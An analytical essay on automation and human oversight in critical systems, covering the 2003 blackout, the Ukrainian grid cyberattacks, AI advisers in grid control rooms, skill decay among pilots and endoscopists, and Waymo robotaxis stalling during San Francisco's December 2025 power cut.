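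A neighbour's control room can serve as a fallback only if its own software is working, and MISO's was not on the afternoon of the blackout. MISO coordinated reliability for FirstEnergy and other utilities in the Midwest, and should have provided a second check on the grid. Around midday, it found an error in its state estimator. An analyst switched off the automatic five-minute runs to investigate, fixed the error, forgot to switch the runs back on and went to lunch. When colleagues noticed at about 14:40, the program could not reach a solution because it had the wrong status for a line in southern Ohio. MISO's tools were not fully working again until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

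Some of this carries over to robots. Operators working remotely cannot distinguish a robot that has found nothing wrong from one that has fallen over and sent nothing. Engineers can deal with this fairly easily by having the robot report at fixed times, so that a missing report raises an alarm. It is harder to catch a robot that finishes its round but misreads a gauge, as the robots in the Thai trial sometimes did, because it reports on time and passes any check that it is running. Somebody has to look at the gauge again to find the error.

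### Ukraine: hours to restore power, months to restore automation

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity distribution companies in Ukraine and opened breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert that the US cybersecurity agency CISA based on interviews with staff at the affected organisations. A customer is usually a household or a business, so more people than that probably lost power.

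Operators noticed the failure immediately. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes how they watched cursors move across their own screens. But they couldn't simply close the breakers again, because the attackers had locked them out and damaged some of the equipment needed for remote restoration. In the terms used above, *D* was close to zero, so the outcome depended mainly on *A*.

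At one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, 30 substations were disconnected for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). Across the three companies, the blackout lasted less than six hours in most places. E&E News attributed the quick recovery to the Soviet-era manual controls that the substations still had. Suzanne Spaulding, then a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, credited "the folks who got in trucks and knew where to go".

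Human crews could restore thirty substations in three hours. Ten crews would be enough if each needed an hour to drive to a substation and restore it. If the drive between substations took two hours, the last customers would wait six hours or more for the same ten crews.

Restoring the automation took far longer. Two months after the attack, all three companies were still running "under constrained operations", according to a CISA alert that SANS and E-ISAC date to 25 February 2016. That July, Sobczak and Behr reported that the hardest-hit companies had spent months in "manual mode" because they could not trust their networks. Neither account gives the date normal operation resumed.

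These months are better evidence of operational capacity than the first night. In an emergency, a company can call in all its staff and pay overtime, but over two months it needs enough people for every shift, including nights when other equipment fails. Each switching job that used to take a click may also require a site visit. The Ukrainian companies evidently managed, but the public accounts don't record how many people they needed or what other work they postponed.

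It also helped that the weather was mild for Ukraine in December, with daytime temperatures above 10°C in parts of the country. Hospitals and important government buildings routinely kept backup generators, and many customers were used to power cuts. SANS and E-ISAC rated the national impact as low because the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's consumers. A similar attack on a large city in a hard frost would have left crews less time to drive to substations.

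### Would a more automated grid have recovered more slowly?

Many people concluded that Ukraine recovered quickly because its grid was old-fashioned, and that an American or Western European grid would have taken longer to recover. The best-known version comes from Robert Lee, a security specialist who co-wrote the SANS and E-ISAC analysis. Andy Greenberg of Wired quotes him in *Sandworm* (2019) as saying that the American grid would be harder to take down than Ukraine's, but "Keeping it down might be easier."

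Lee's argument is mainly about the repair crews' experience. Ukrainian utilities had plenty of ordinary equipment failures, so they had fleets of trucks and crews who were used to switching power back on at substations. American utilities have fewer blackouts, so their crews get less practice, and not all of them could mount the same effort.

Others point to the equipment. A forum post, *Ukraine power grid hack first confirmed example in the wild*, summarises a Wired article in which experts said that many American control systems have no manual backup, so engineers would have to reprogram or replace the controllers before they could restore power. If this is true of a substation, even an experienced crew could do little on arrival. Like Lee, Law in Action's *Hacking the Power Grid* describes automated Western grids as much tougher targets, but predicts that a successful attack on one would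 be a lot harder to repair.

All of this is expert judgement based on one attack. Nobody has seen the same attack on a more automated grid, so there is nothing to compare with Ukraine's six hours. The four days that some Americans waited in 2003 aren't a fair comparison, because that blackout was vastly larger and shut down power stations across the region, whereas the Ukrainian crews only had to reconnect customers to a national grid that was still running.

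The Ukrainian companies had automated their networks and kept the manual controls, so the case doesn't really compare a manual grid with an automated one. SANS and E-ISAC found that the level of automation made the companies interesting targets, because it allowed someone to open breakers remotely at a number of substations. The case suggests that automation does less harm to recovery when a utility keeps the old controls and people who can use them.

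In a second attack, in December 2016, attackers opened every breaker at a transmission station north of Kyiv, and operators restored power in about an hour, according to Greenberg's *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* (2019). That was faster than in 2015, but only one station was involved rather than dozens. Greenberg argues that the attackers had intended much more damage. If they had destroyed equipment, neither manual controls nor skilled crews would have restored the station in an hour. The extent of the damage may therefore matter more than the degree of automation.

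The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* reports that some observers credit the later resilience of Ukraine's grid partly to skilled use of manual override when operators could not see the whole system. They also credit familiarity with Russian tactics, good security habits and foreign technical help, so it is hard to say how much manual skill contributed on its own.

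American officials disagreed about how worried to be. Gerry Cauley, then head of NERC, told Congress in April 2016 that North American security controls were very different from Ukraine's and that "we are well prepared", as E&E News reported. His assurance was mostly about keeping attackers out. On recovery, a joint review by NERC and the federal energy regulator found that all nine utilities it examined had detailed restoration plans. The 102-page report also suggested ways to improve them.

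A utility that once ran its equipment manually may not be able to do so again after the people who did it have retired. Tom Fanning, who ran the utility Southern Company, was nonetheless confident about a return to manual operation, saying "We used to do it." Michael Assante, who also co-wrote the SANS and E-ISAC analysis, wanted to put people and non-programmable controls back into the most important parts of the grid. He and two colleagues recalled a worker named Fred who used to sleep at a substation with his dog and change settings when asked. Marty Edwards, who led the government's response team for industrial control systems, replied that manual control is easier to maintain in one small region than across several states. This is the driving problem again, since a utility with distant substations would need many workers like Fred.

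A utility that judges automation by average outage time will undervalue its manual controls, because the average doesn't reflect the extra harm of one long outage. Suppose remote switching cuts a customer's ordinary outages from five hours a year to three, but makes a once-in-twenty-years attack last 30 hours instead of six. The extra 24 hours, spread over twenty years, come to 1.2 hours a year, so the customer still has 0.8 fewer hours of outage a year on average. By that measure, slower recovery from a rare attack might be worth accepting. But thirty hours without heating in January do more harm than thirty separate hours over a decade, and backup generators run out of fuel in a long outage.

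Lee's claim is plausible for a utility that has removed manual controls and cut its crews, which would probably recover more slowly from an attack that disabled its automation. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that more automation in itself slows recovery. A utility could cheaply test how quickly it would recover by switching off remote control in one district and timing its crews.

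### AI in Western control rooms

Western grid operators plan to use AI with the same screens and alarms that failed in Ohio. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, lists uses in planning and daily operation. Machine learning can improve forecasts, and decision-support software can give operators real-time insights and recommendations so that they decide faster in critical moments. As ERCOT describes it, the operators still make the decisions, so a human remains in the loop.

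Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, presents generative AI as the next step in a progression from slide rules to computers and the internet. Kroposki directs the power systems centre at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory formerly called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Before the name change, the laboratory worked on eGridGPT, a generative model for the electric grid. Kroposki notes that the industry has used some kind of AI for decades, so the new element is language models.

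He warns that even regular weather can cause many alarms. He also cites the Texas storm of February 2021, when demand reached 69 gigawatts, compared with a typical winter peak of 57 and a figure of 67 for an extreme winter. Operators that day faced more alarms than usual. They would most welcome help in such conditions, but as Sharma and Pursiainen would point out, a model trained on past data then has the least to go on.

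The nearest European equivalent is the work of CIGRE, a Paris-based international association of grid engineers. In 2022 it set up a working group to study AI from the point of view of the people who operate power networks, and the group finished in mid-2024. The group sees a role for AI in handling data overload, unfamiliar operating conditions and the mental load on operators. It also wants everyone involved to understand how mature the tools are and what risks they bring.

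These are accounts of what AI could do, and they come from organisations with an interest in developing it. ERCOT goes further, claiming that AI has already proven its ability to improve real-time decisions. Showing that for a control room would require comparing operators with and without the tool, including on days when its advice was wrong.

Western grids let some software act without an operator's approval. Automatic generation control, for example, adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds to match demand, but it follows fixed rules, as a relay does. The learning systems that ERCOT describes have less authority, much like China's Guangming model today.

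Operators can become dependent on a system that only advises them. FirstEnergy's alarm program opened no breakers and gave no orders, but operators relied on it so heavily for their picture of the grid that they disbelieved people who phoned in accurate reports. An AI tool that sorts alarms or recommends actions would influence operators in the same way, and probably more, because it would also explain what the alarms meant.

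The events of 2003 support arguments both for and against AI in control rooms. MISO's operators received signals that FirstEnergy's breakers had opened, but missed them. The signals named breakers rather than lines, so operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. Software that turned those signals into a plain sentence, such as "Harding–Chamberlin is out of service", might have given MISO the warning it lacked. The best argument for AI in control rooms is that it could help operators understand accurate alarms like these in time.

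If a storm sets off 2,000 alarms in an hour, an operator who reads one every five seconds gets through 720. An AI tool that groups the alarms into 40 incidents lets the operator read everything. But if the tool leaves out a serious incident, the operator can find it only in the original list, which is too long to read and which the operator has got out of the habit of reading. A simple check that the alarm program was running could have solved FirstEnergy's problem, but it would not catch this omission, because the tool would still be running.

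The tool's advice also needs testing, for example by trying each recommendation on a simulated copy of the grid before anyone carries it out. This would catch a proposal to open a breaker when doing so would overload another line, but not an error in the data that the simulation and the AI share, such as a tripped line that both treat as in service. MISO's state estimator had this problem in 2003, and a more fluent program would have done no better with the same data.

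CISA recommends that operators of industrial control systems make and practise contingency plans that assume the control system is actively working against safe operation. CISA gave this advice in response to an attack, but it also applies to AI advisers. An operator who follows it needs some information about the grid that doesn't pass through the AI, such as readings from instruments wired directly to the control room or a call to a neighbouring utility. FirstEnergy had both in 2003. The direct instruments showed mostly frequency, which revealed little. The neighbouring utilities gave correct information, but nobody at FirstEnergy believed it for more than an hour.

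## Automation and human skill: airline pilots and endoscopists

Airline pilots and endoscopists (doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera on a flexible tube) are better evidence than FirstEnergy's operators about whether automation makes skilled people worse at their work, because both groups learned their jobs thoroughly and researchers later tested them with the automation switched off.

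### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make an operator's job harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft. In her account, a designer who considers people unreliable automates as much of their work as possible, leaving operators with whatever was too hard to specify in advance. They also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

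Operators who take over from automation need skills that it has stopped them from practising. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new level of output with few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching automation run the plant may now control it like a beginner. Taking over also demands more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong with the plant.

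Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators who take over also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Operators who take over suddenly haven't had time to do so, and would be at a disadvantage even if their skills had not faded.

Monitoring an automatic system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. FirstEnergy's operators took almost an hour and a half to notice that theirs had failed. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

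She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also warned that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors could not be expected to have the same skills. Her paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiments.

### Pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours. A copilot working for the researchers followed each pilot's orders but gave no advice, so the pilot had to think alone.

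The 16 pilots flew fairly well by hand, though only two practised even occasionally with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, turned off. On the arrival, the pilots missed 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot on and 7 of 48 with both aids off, a difference that could easily be chance. More automation did not always help. When pilots broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed 12 of 32 speeds if they steered by hand with the flight director on, but only 2 of 32 with it off.

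The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it from one stage of the route to the next. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacon. All 16 had trained in this but none still practised it, and only one finished without a significant error.

| Task without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
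| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Nearly all of the pilots could still operate the equipment, but they had trouble checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what to do next.

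In the last test, the researchers gave the pilots false instrument readings and secretly disabled the automatic warnings. When the altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but 12 still followed it away from their assigned altitude. The researchers also blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Again every pilot noticed something odd, but 15 of the 16 followed the false speed until they got a warning that the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. Half the pilots got at most two of these warnings before they resolved the problem, and the other half got between 4 and 13.

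These results support Bainbridge's argument more for mental skills than for physical ones. They also match a 1971 experiment, described by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their sense of position got significantly worse.

However, nobody had tested the 16 pilots before they spent years with automation, so the study cannot measure how much skill any of them had lost. The case for skill decay is strongest for navigation, because all the pilots had once trained in it. It is weaker for the false readings, which may be hard for anyone.

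Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their minds were off the flight 20% of the time under full automation and 7% of the time under the least automation. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Perhaps they lost the skill because they had stopped following what the computer did, but inattentive pilots might make more mistakes at any level of automation.

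### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris had a similar airspeed failure over the Atlantic. Ice crystals blocked the sensors, the speed readings disagreed and the autopilot switched itself off. The airspeed fault lasted only about a minute. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigator, the pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

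The Air France pilots knew within seconds that the autopilot was off, but they never understood that the aircraft had stalled. The time to notice a failure, *D* in the condition *D* + *A* < *T*, therefore has to include the time people need to understand the failure.

The BEA identified other causes besides the sudden handover. The two copilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. The captain was resting when the trouble began, and the copilots did not divide the work clearly. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, the correct response to a stall. Other crews had already reported icing in the same type of sensor.

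The accident is better evidence about sudden handovers than about skill decay, because the copilots had never received the relevant training. But the simulator study suggests that the crew was not unusually weak, since 15 of 16 experienced pilots also followed a false airspeed reading until they were close to a stall.

### Endoscopists in Poland

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

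Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. For a separate trial, the software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in about the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

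Before they began using AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Given the margin of error, the six-point fall could be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Operational capacity, *n* × *r*, would not reflect a decline like this if *r* counted only finished jobs, because an endoscopist who overlooks more adenomas can still do the same number of colonoscopies a day.

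### Other explanations for the fall

Other changes between the two periods could also have lowered the detection rate. On 1 January 2022, weeks after the centres introduced the AI, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 (with and without AI) in the second, which was about as long. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each search took. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

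The results with AI make the cause harder to identify. After the software arrived, endoscopists using it found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which is still below the original 28.4%. Either their searching had got so much worse that the AI could not make up for it, or there were fewer adenomas to find. If the second is true, some of the six-point fall had nothing to do with skill. (The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be chance.)

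Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest. At one of these, the rate fell by about 12 percentage points from 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

It is also hard to believe that doctors with decades of experience forgot within three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in that time, though they make the point to rule out ordinary drift in skill. They suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the problem is attention, which might recover much faster than a forgotten skill.

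In a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading. They suggest that doctors who trust AI to spot adenomas may put more effort into other parts of the job, such as examining blind spots. This shift would be harmless as long as hospitals preserved the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the study's researchers describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for better trials. The most informative trial would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for some months and then test them all without it.

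### Japan and Norway

Two later studies found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre for three years while half of its examination rooms had AI. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists whose detection rates were high at the start improved, and the rest stayed about the same. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 Norwegian endoscopists work without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, so the conflicting results do not come from opposing groups of researchers.

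| Study | Country | Colonoscopies, with and without AI | Detection without AI, before and after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Poland | 2,177 | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | Japan | 4,712 | No decline over three years |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Norway | 5,013 | Experienced: 28.3%, then 27.2%. Inexperienced: 31.9%, then 36.3%. Neither change significant |

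The Norwegian study is the closest to a replication, but it does not refute the Polish result. For the experienced endoscopists, the margin of error allows a fall of about five points. The study also counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the missed adenomas were probably mostly small, and the Norwegian measure could overlook a similar loss. The less experienced doctors had on average 17 more months in the study by the final phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill, although Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time.

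The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) welcomes the Japanese study's results but notes that it covered only one centre and that the team included developers of the software. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that endoscopists found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it, and suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Another possible explanation is that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI, which would make the comparison of adenoma detection between rooms unreliable too.

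In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not show how large or lasting the effect is. That seems right for colonoscopy, where a large and general loss of skill within months now looks unlikely, but a smaller loss of skill, or a loss of attention on days without AI, remains possible.

### Safer on average

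Automation may do more good than harm even if it does erode skills. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s while cockpits have become more automated, although better engines, weather radar and collision warnings introduced in the same decades may explain some of the improvement.

Suppose, for illustration, that a million flights flown by hand would produce five accidents. Automation cuts the accidents in routine flight to one, but on ten of the million flights it suddenly hands control back to the pilots. If well-practised pilots have an accident in one of those ten handovers, the total is two accidents. If skill decay raises this to three in ten, the total is four. Skill decay would double the number of accidents, but there would still be one fewer than without automation.

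A similar calculation is possible for colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If using AI also lowered doctors' detection rate without it by six points, hospitals would still have a higher overall rate as long as they used AI in more than about 43% of colonoscopies. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerate the benefit, because doctors in the comparison groups may already have become worse at working without AI. In their own data, AI seems to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both figures are below the rate before AI was introduced.

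Good average performance is a weaker argument for automation in a power grid than in aviation. When an autopilot disconnects, only that flight's crew has to take over. A software fault or a storm can require every grid operator in a region to take over at once, so a decline in their skills would affect the whole region.

### Does practice preserve skill?

The evidence for practice as a remedy is thinner than one might expect. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but those seven handled the false readings no better than the others. With groups this small, the study could have detected only a large benefit. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover a few familiar failures and not prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones.

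They recommend more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis, and cite evidence that even computer-based simulators may help. The alternative is to have pilots follow the automation more actively, but they doubt that people can do this for long with a system that rarely fails.

Bainbridge preferred to let operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. Where this was impractical, she recommended simulators. A very simple simulator can teach operators how a plant behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted trainers to teach general strategies and give operators problems whose answers they didn't already know. She saw little sense in training operators to follow instructions and then relying on their intelligence.

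Van de Sande and colleagues propose that doctors regularly work with the AI switched off. The Polish endoscopists were in effect already doing this, since they did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. Their detection rate in those colonoscopies was still lower than before AI arrived. If AI caused the drop, it can hardly have done so through a shortage of practice. Employers may therefore need to check how well people work without the system, as well as how often. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately.

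### What carries over to power grids and transport

The difference between physical and mental skills probably carries over best to infrastructure. The Ukrainian crews who restored power in 2015 mostly had to drive to substations and close breakers, which they did often. That skill should survive some neglect. Working out the state of a grid without a state estimator is more like navigating without a flight management computer, and control-room operators are likely to lose that skill sooner. If a utility gives most of its inspection rounds to robots, its staff are more likely to lose the ability to diagnose an odd reading than the ability to walk the round.

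The time people have to respond varies by job. A pilot has minutes at most and cannot stop the aircraft, while a train can usually stop and an inspection can wait a day. Grid operators are in between, with 30 minutes to restore a safety margin under the 2003 rules. Bainbridge recommended that the system shut itself down where stopping is simple and inexpensive. This would spare people from having to take over suddenly.

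Endoscopy is the closest match for robot inspection, because a person searches images for faults while software points some of them out. But endoscopists using AI still guide the camera and look at the whole bowel themselves. Inspectors who stay in an office and see only the images a robot has flagged would get much less practice, so reassuring results from Japan and Norway may not apply to them.

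Utilities would also find it harder to detect a decline. Endoscopists find adenomas in roughly a quarter of colonoscopies, so about 800 colonoscopies before and 800 after give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%. If inspectors found a serious fault on only 1% of rounds, a utility would need more than 30,000 rounds in each period to detect a proportionate fall. It would do better to set up known faults at a training site and count how many its inspectors find. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing how often computers fail because operators would stop trusting them, which is a good reason to keep such tests out of live operations.

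All the pilots in Casner's study had learned to fly without automation before relying on it. Casner and colleagues caution that their finding, that pilots largely kept their hand-flying skills, may not hold if airlines reduce that early training. Similarly, recruits who join a utility after it adopts inspection robots may never have inspected a substation without them. The utility could measure how much this matters by testing its newest and most experienced inspectors on the same planted faults.

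## Driverless taxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel who can take over at once, as a pilot or endoscopist can. When its software cannot decide what to do, it sends a request to an assistant who may be on another continent. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco set off so many requests that the assistants fell behind. Cars run by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, stood at dark junctions with their hazard lights on. The case is direct evidence about embodied AI, though it shows machines depending on people rather than the reverse.

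### From the first dark signals to the end of service

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Traffic signals failed across a wide area, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home. The outage disrupted public transport as well as Waymo. The local metro and light-rail systems had to reduce service, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

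Most of the times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the company's passenger service. The mayor's text messages and the 16:00 statement come from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), reprinted from the San Francisco Chronicle.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals fail, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
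| 15:00 | Waymo begins to recall some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 16:00 | Waymo tells the Chronicle that its cars are still serving the city |
| 17:00 | Requests for help rise well above the usual level, and answers slow down |
| 17:46 | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the parking and recall of cars |
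| 20:24 | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the places he named are clear |

Waymo's cars had handled dark traffic signals for about five hours before the trouble began. The company resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

### What Waymo and the city counted

Waymo published its own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, three days later. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 such signals that Saturday. Sometimes, however, a car requests confirmation from a person before proceeding. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

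At a conference with the state regulator on 9 January, a Waymo representative declined to say how many cars had waited, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company voluntarily disclosed the number three weeks later. Between noon and 23:00, 829 of its cars had spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

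Some later reports mistakenly gave the number of those stops as the number of cars. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Only 829 cars were in the area, and they averaged almost two long stops each.

Waymo argues that even the correct number is a poor measure of how much its cars disrupted traffic, because it includes cars that were stuck in ordinary congestion or behind somebody else's stationary vehicle. That is fair, but the count could also understate the problem, because a car that blocks a junction for 40 minutes counts as one stop, the same as a car that pauses for two minutes. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives would not tell the city's supervisors (its elected council) how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The figure of 7,000 successful crossings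 has a similar limitation, because it covers the whole day, including the hours when the assistants were keeping up.

Waymo and SFCTA roughly agree on how many cars people had to move. Waymo reported in its filing that the car drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops, which leaves at most 63 where it did not. A spokesman later told KQED that the company knew of 62 retrievals by its own roadside staff or tow trucks, plus two cars that first responders had moved. SFCTA counted at least 63, including at least two handled by first responders.

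The city complained mainly about a few cars. By SFCTA's account, three or more of them got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed fire crews heading to two fires, one of them at the substation. Three cars are fewer than one in 250 of the fleet's cars in the area, so the fleet could do well on average and still cause serious trouble if a few cars stopped in the wrong places.

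The city also struggled to reach Waymo. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the Department of Emergency Management, told the supervisors that her dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, The Voice of San Francisco reported. One of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor reached an executive quickly, but only because he had her number. Waymo did not contest any of this. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, said, "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

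### Advice that works like permission

Waymo says its assistants do not drive the cars. According to its letter to Senator Edward Markey dated 17 February 2026, they are not assigned to watch particular cars either. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a shared pool. An available assistant with the right certification looks at the scene and gives information or suggests a path, which the software can reject. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the assistant then returns to the pool. A senior team based in the United States handles collisions, police and towing.

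A remote assistant can send suggestions to a stranded car but cannot steer it out of a junction. One Waymo tool lets a specialist move a stopped car at two miles an hour, but it is meant for getting the car onto the shoulder of a fast road, and nobody had used it outside training when Waymo wrote the letter. If suggestions fail, somebody has to go to the car.

The letter also states that the software settles the vast majority of requests before the assistant has replied, but this does not describe the cars that stalled on 20 December. According to the company's filing, a car that asks for confirmation at a dark signal waits until an assistant has dealt with the request. Such a car has a human in the loop in Sharma and Pursiainen's sense, even if the company calls the assistant's answer advice.

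Under a widely used standard for classifying automated vehicles, a level 4 vehicle can bring itself to a safe state without human help, while a level 3 vehicle may need a person to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it simply stops in a live traffic lane to wait for help when a human driver would not. For four years he has pushed for the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe state. Stopping usually makes a car safer for its passengers, but on a street that fire engines need, it shifts the risk to other people.

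Soon after the power cut, several experts told Axios that they suspected a loss of mobile-phone coverage had cut the cars off from their assistants. Waymo's account points instead to a backlog, which fits its description of the cars' safeguards. According to its letter, a car that loses its connection completely can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. On 20 December the connection apparently worked but the answers came late, so some cars stayed where they were. They might have cleared the junctions sooner if they had lost the connection completely.

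A time limit on waiting would remove this gap. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that if an assistant does not respond for any reason, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. A dense city has fewer places to pull over than a motorway, and in gridlock a car may not be able to reach any of them. But a car that starts looking after one minute will find a space more often than one that waits until the street is full.

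### How the queue grew

About 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). KQED reported that the company employs 70, but keeping 70 on duty day and night takes several shifts of staff. Waymo's figure dates from eight weeks after the power cut, so the number working that evening may have been different.

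Seventy assistants can be enough for 3,000 cars when the cars run into difficulty independently of one another. Suppose each car sends one request an hour, and an assistant needs a minute to answer it. The assistants would then receive an average of 50 requests a minute, and more than 70 in only about three minutes out of every thousand. Sharing assistants between cities also helps, because a bad hour in one city rarely coincides with a bad hour in another.

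In a power cut, requests are no longer independent, because hundreds of cars meet the same problem in the same hour. If requests rose to 100 a minute and the assistants could answer only 70, the queue would grow by 30 cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars would be waiting, and the last would wait another 8.6 minutes (600 ÷ 70). Hardly anyone would wait at 60 requests a minute, but at 100 the wait would keep getting longer until the surge ended. A service can therefore seem amply staffed for years and then fail within half an hour.

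The example overstates the queue in one respect, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If all 100 requests a minute came from the 829 cars in the area, each car would send one about every eight minutes. The queue would level off at around 250 cars, each waiting about three and a half minutes, which is still long enough for every wait to count as a stoppage.

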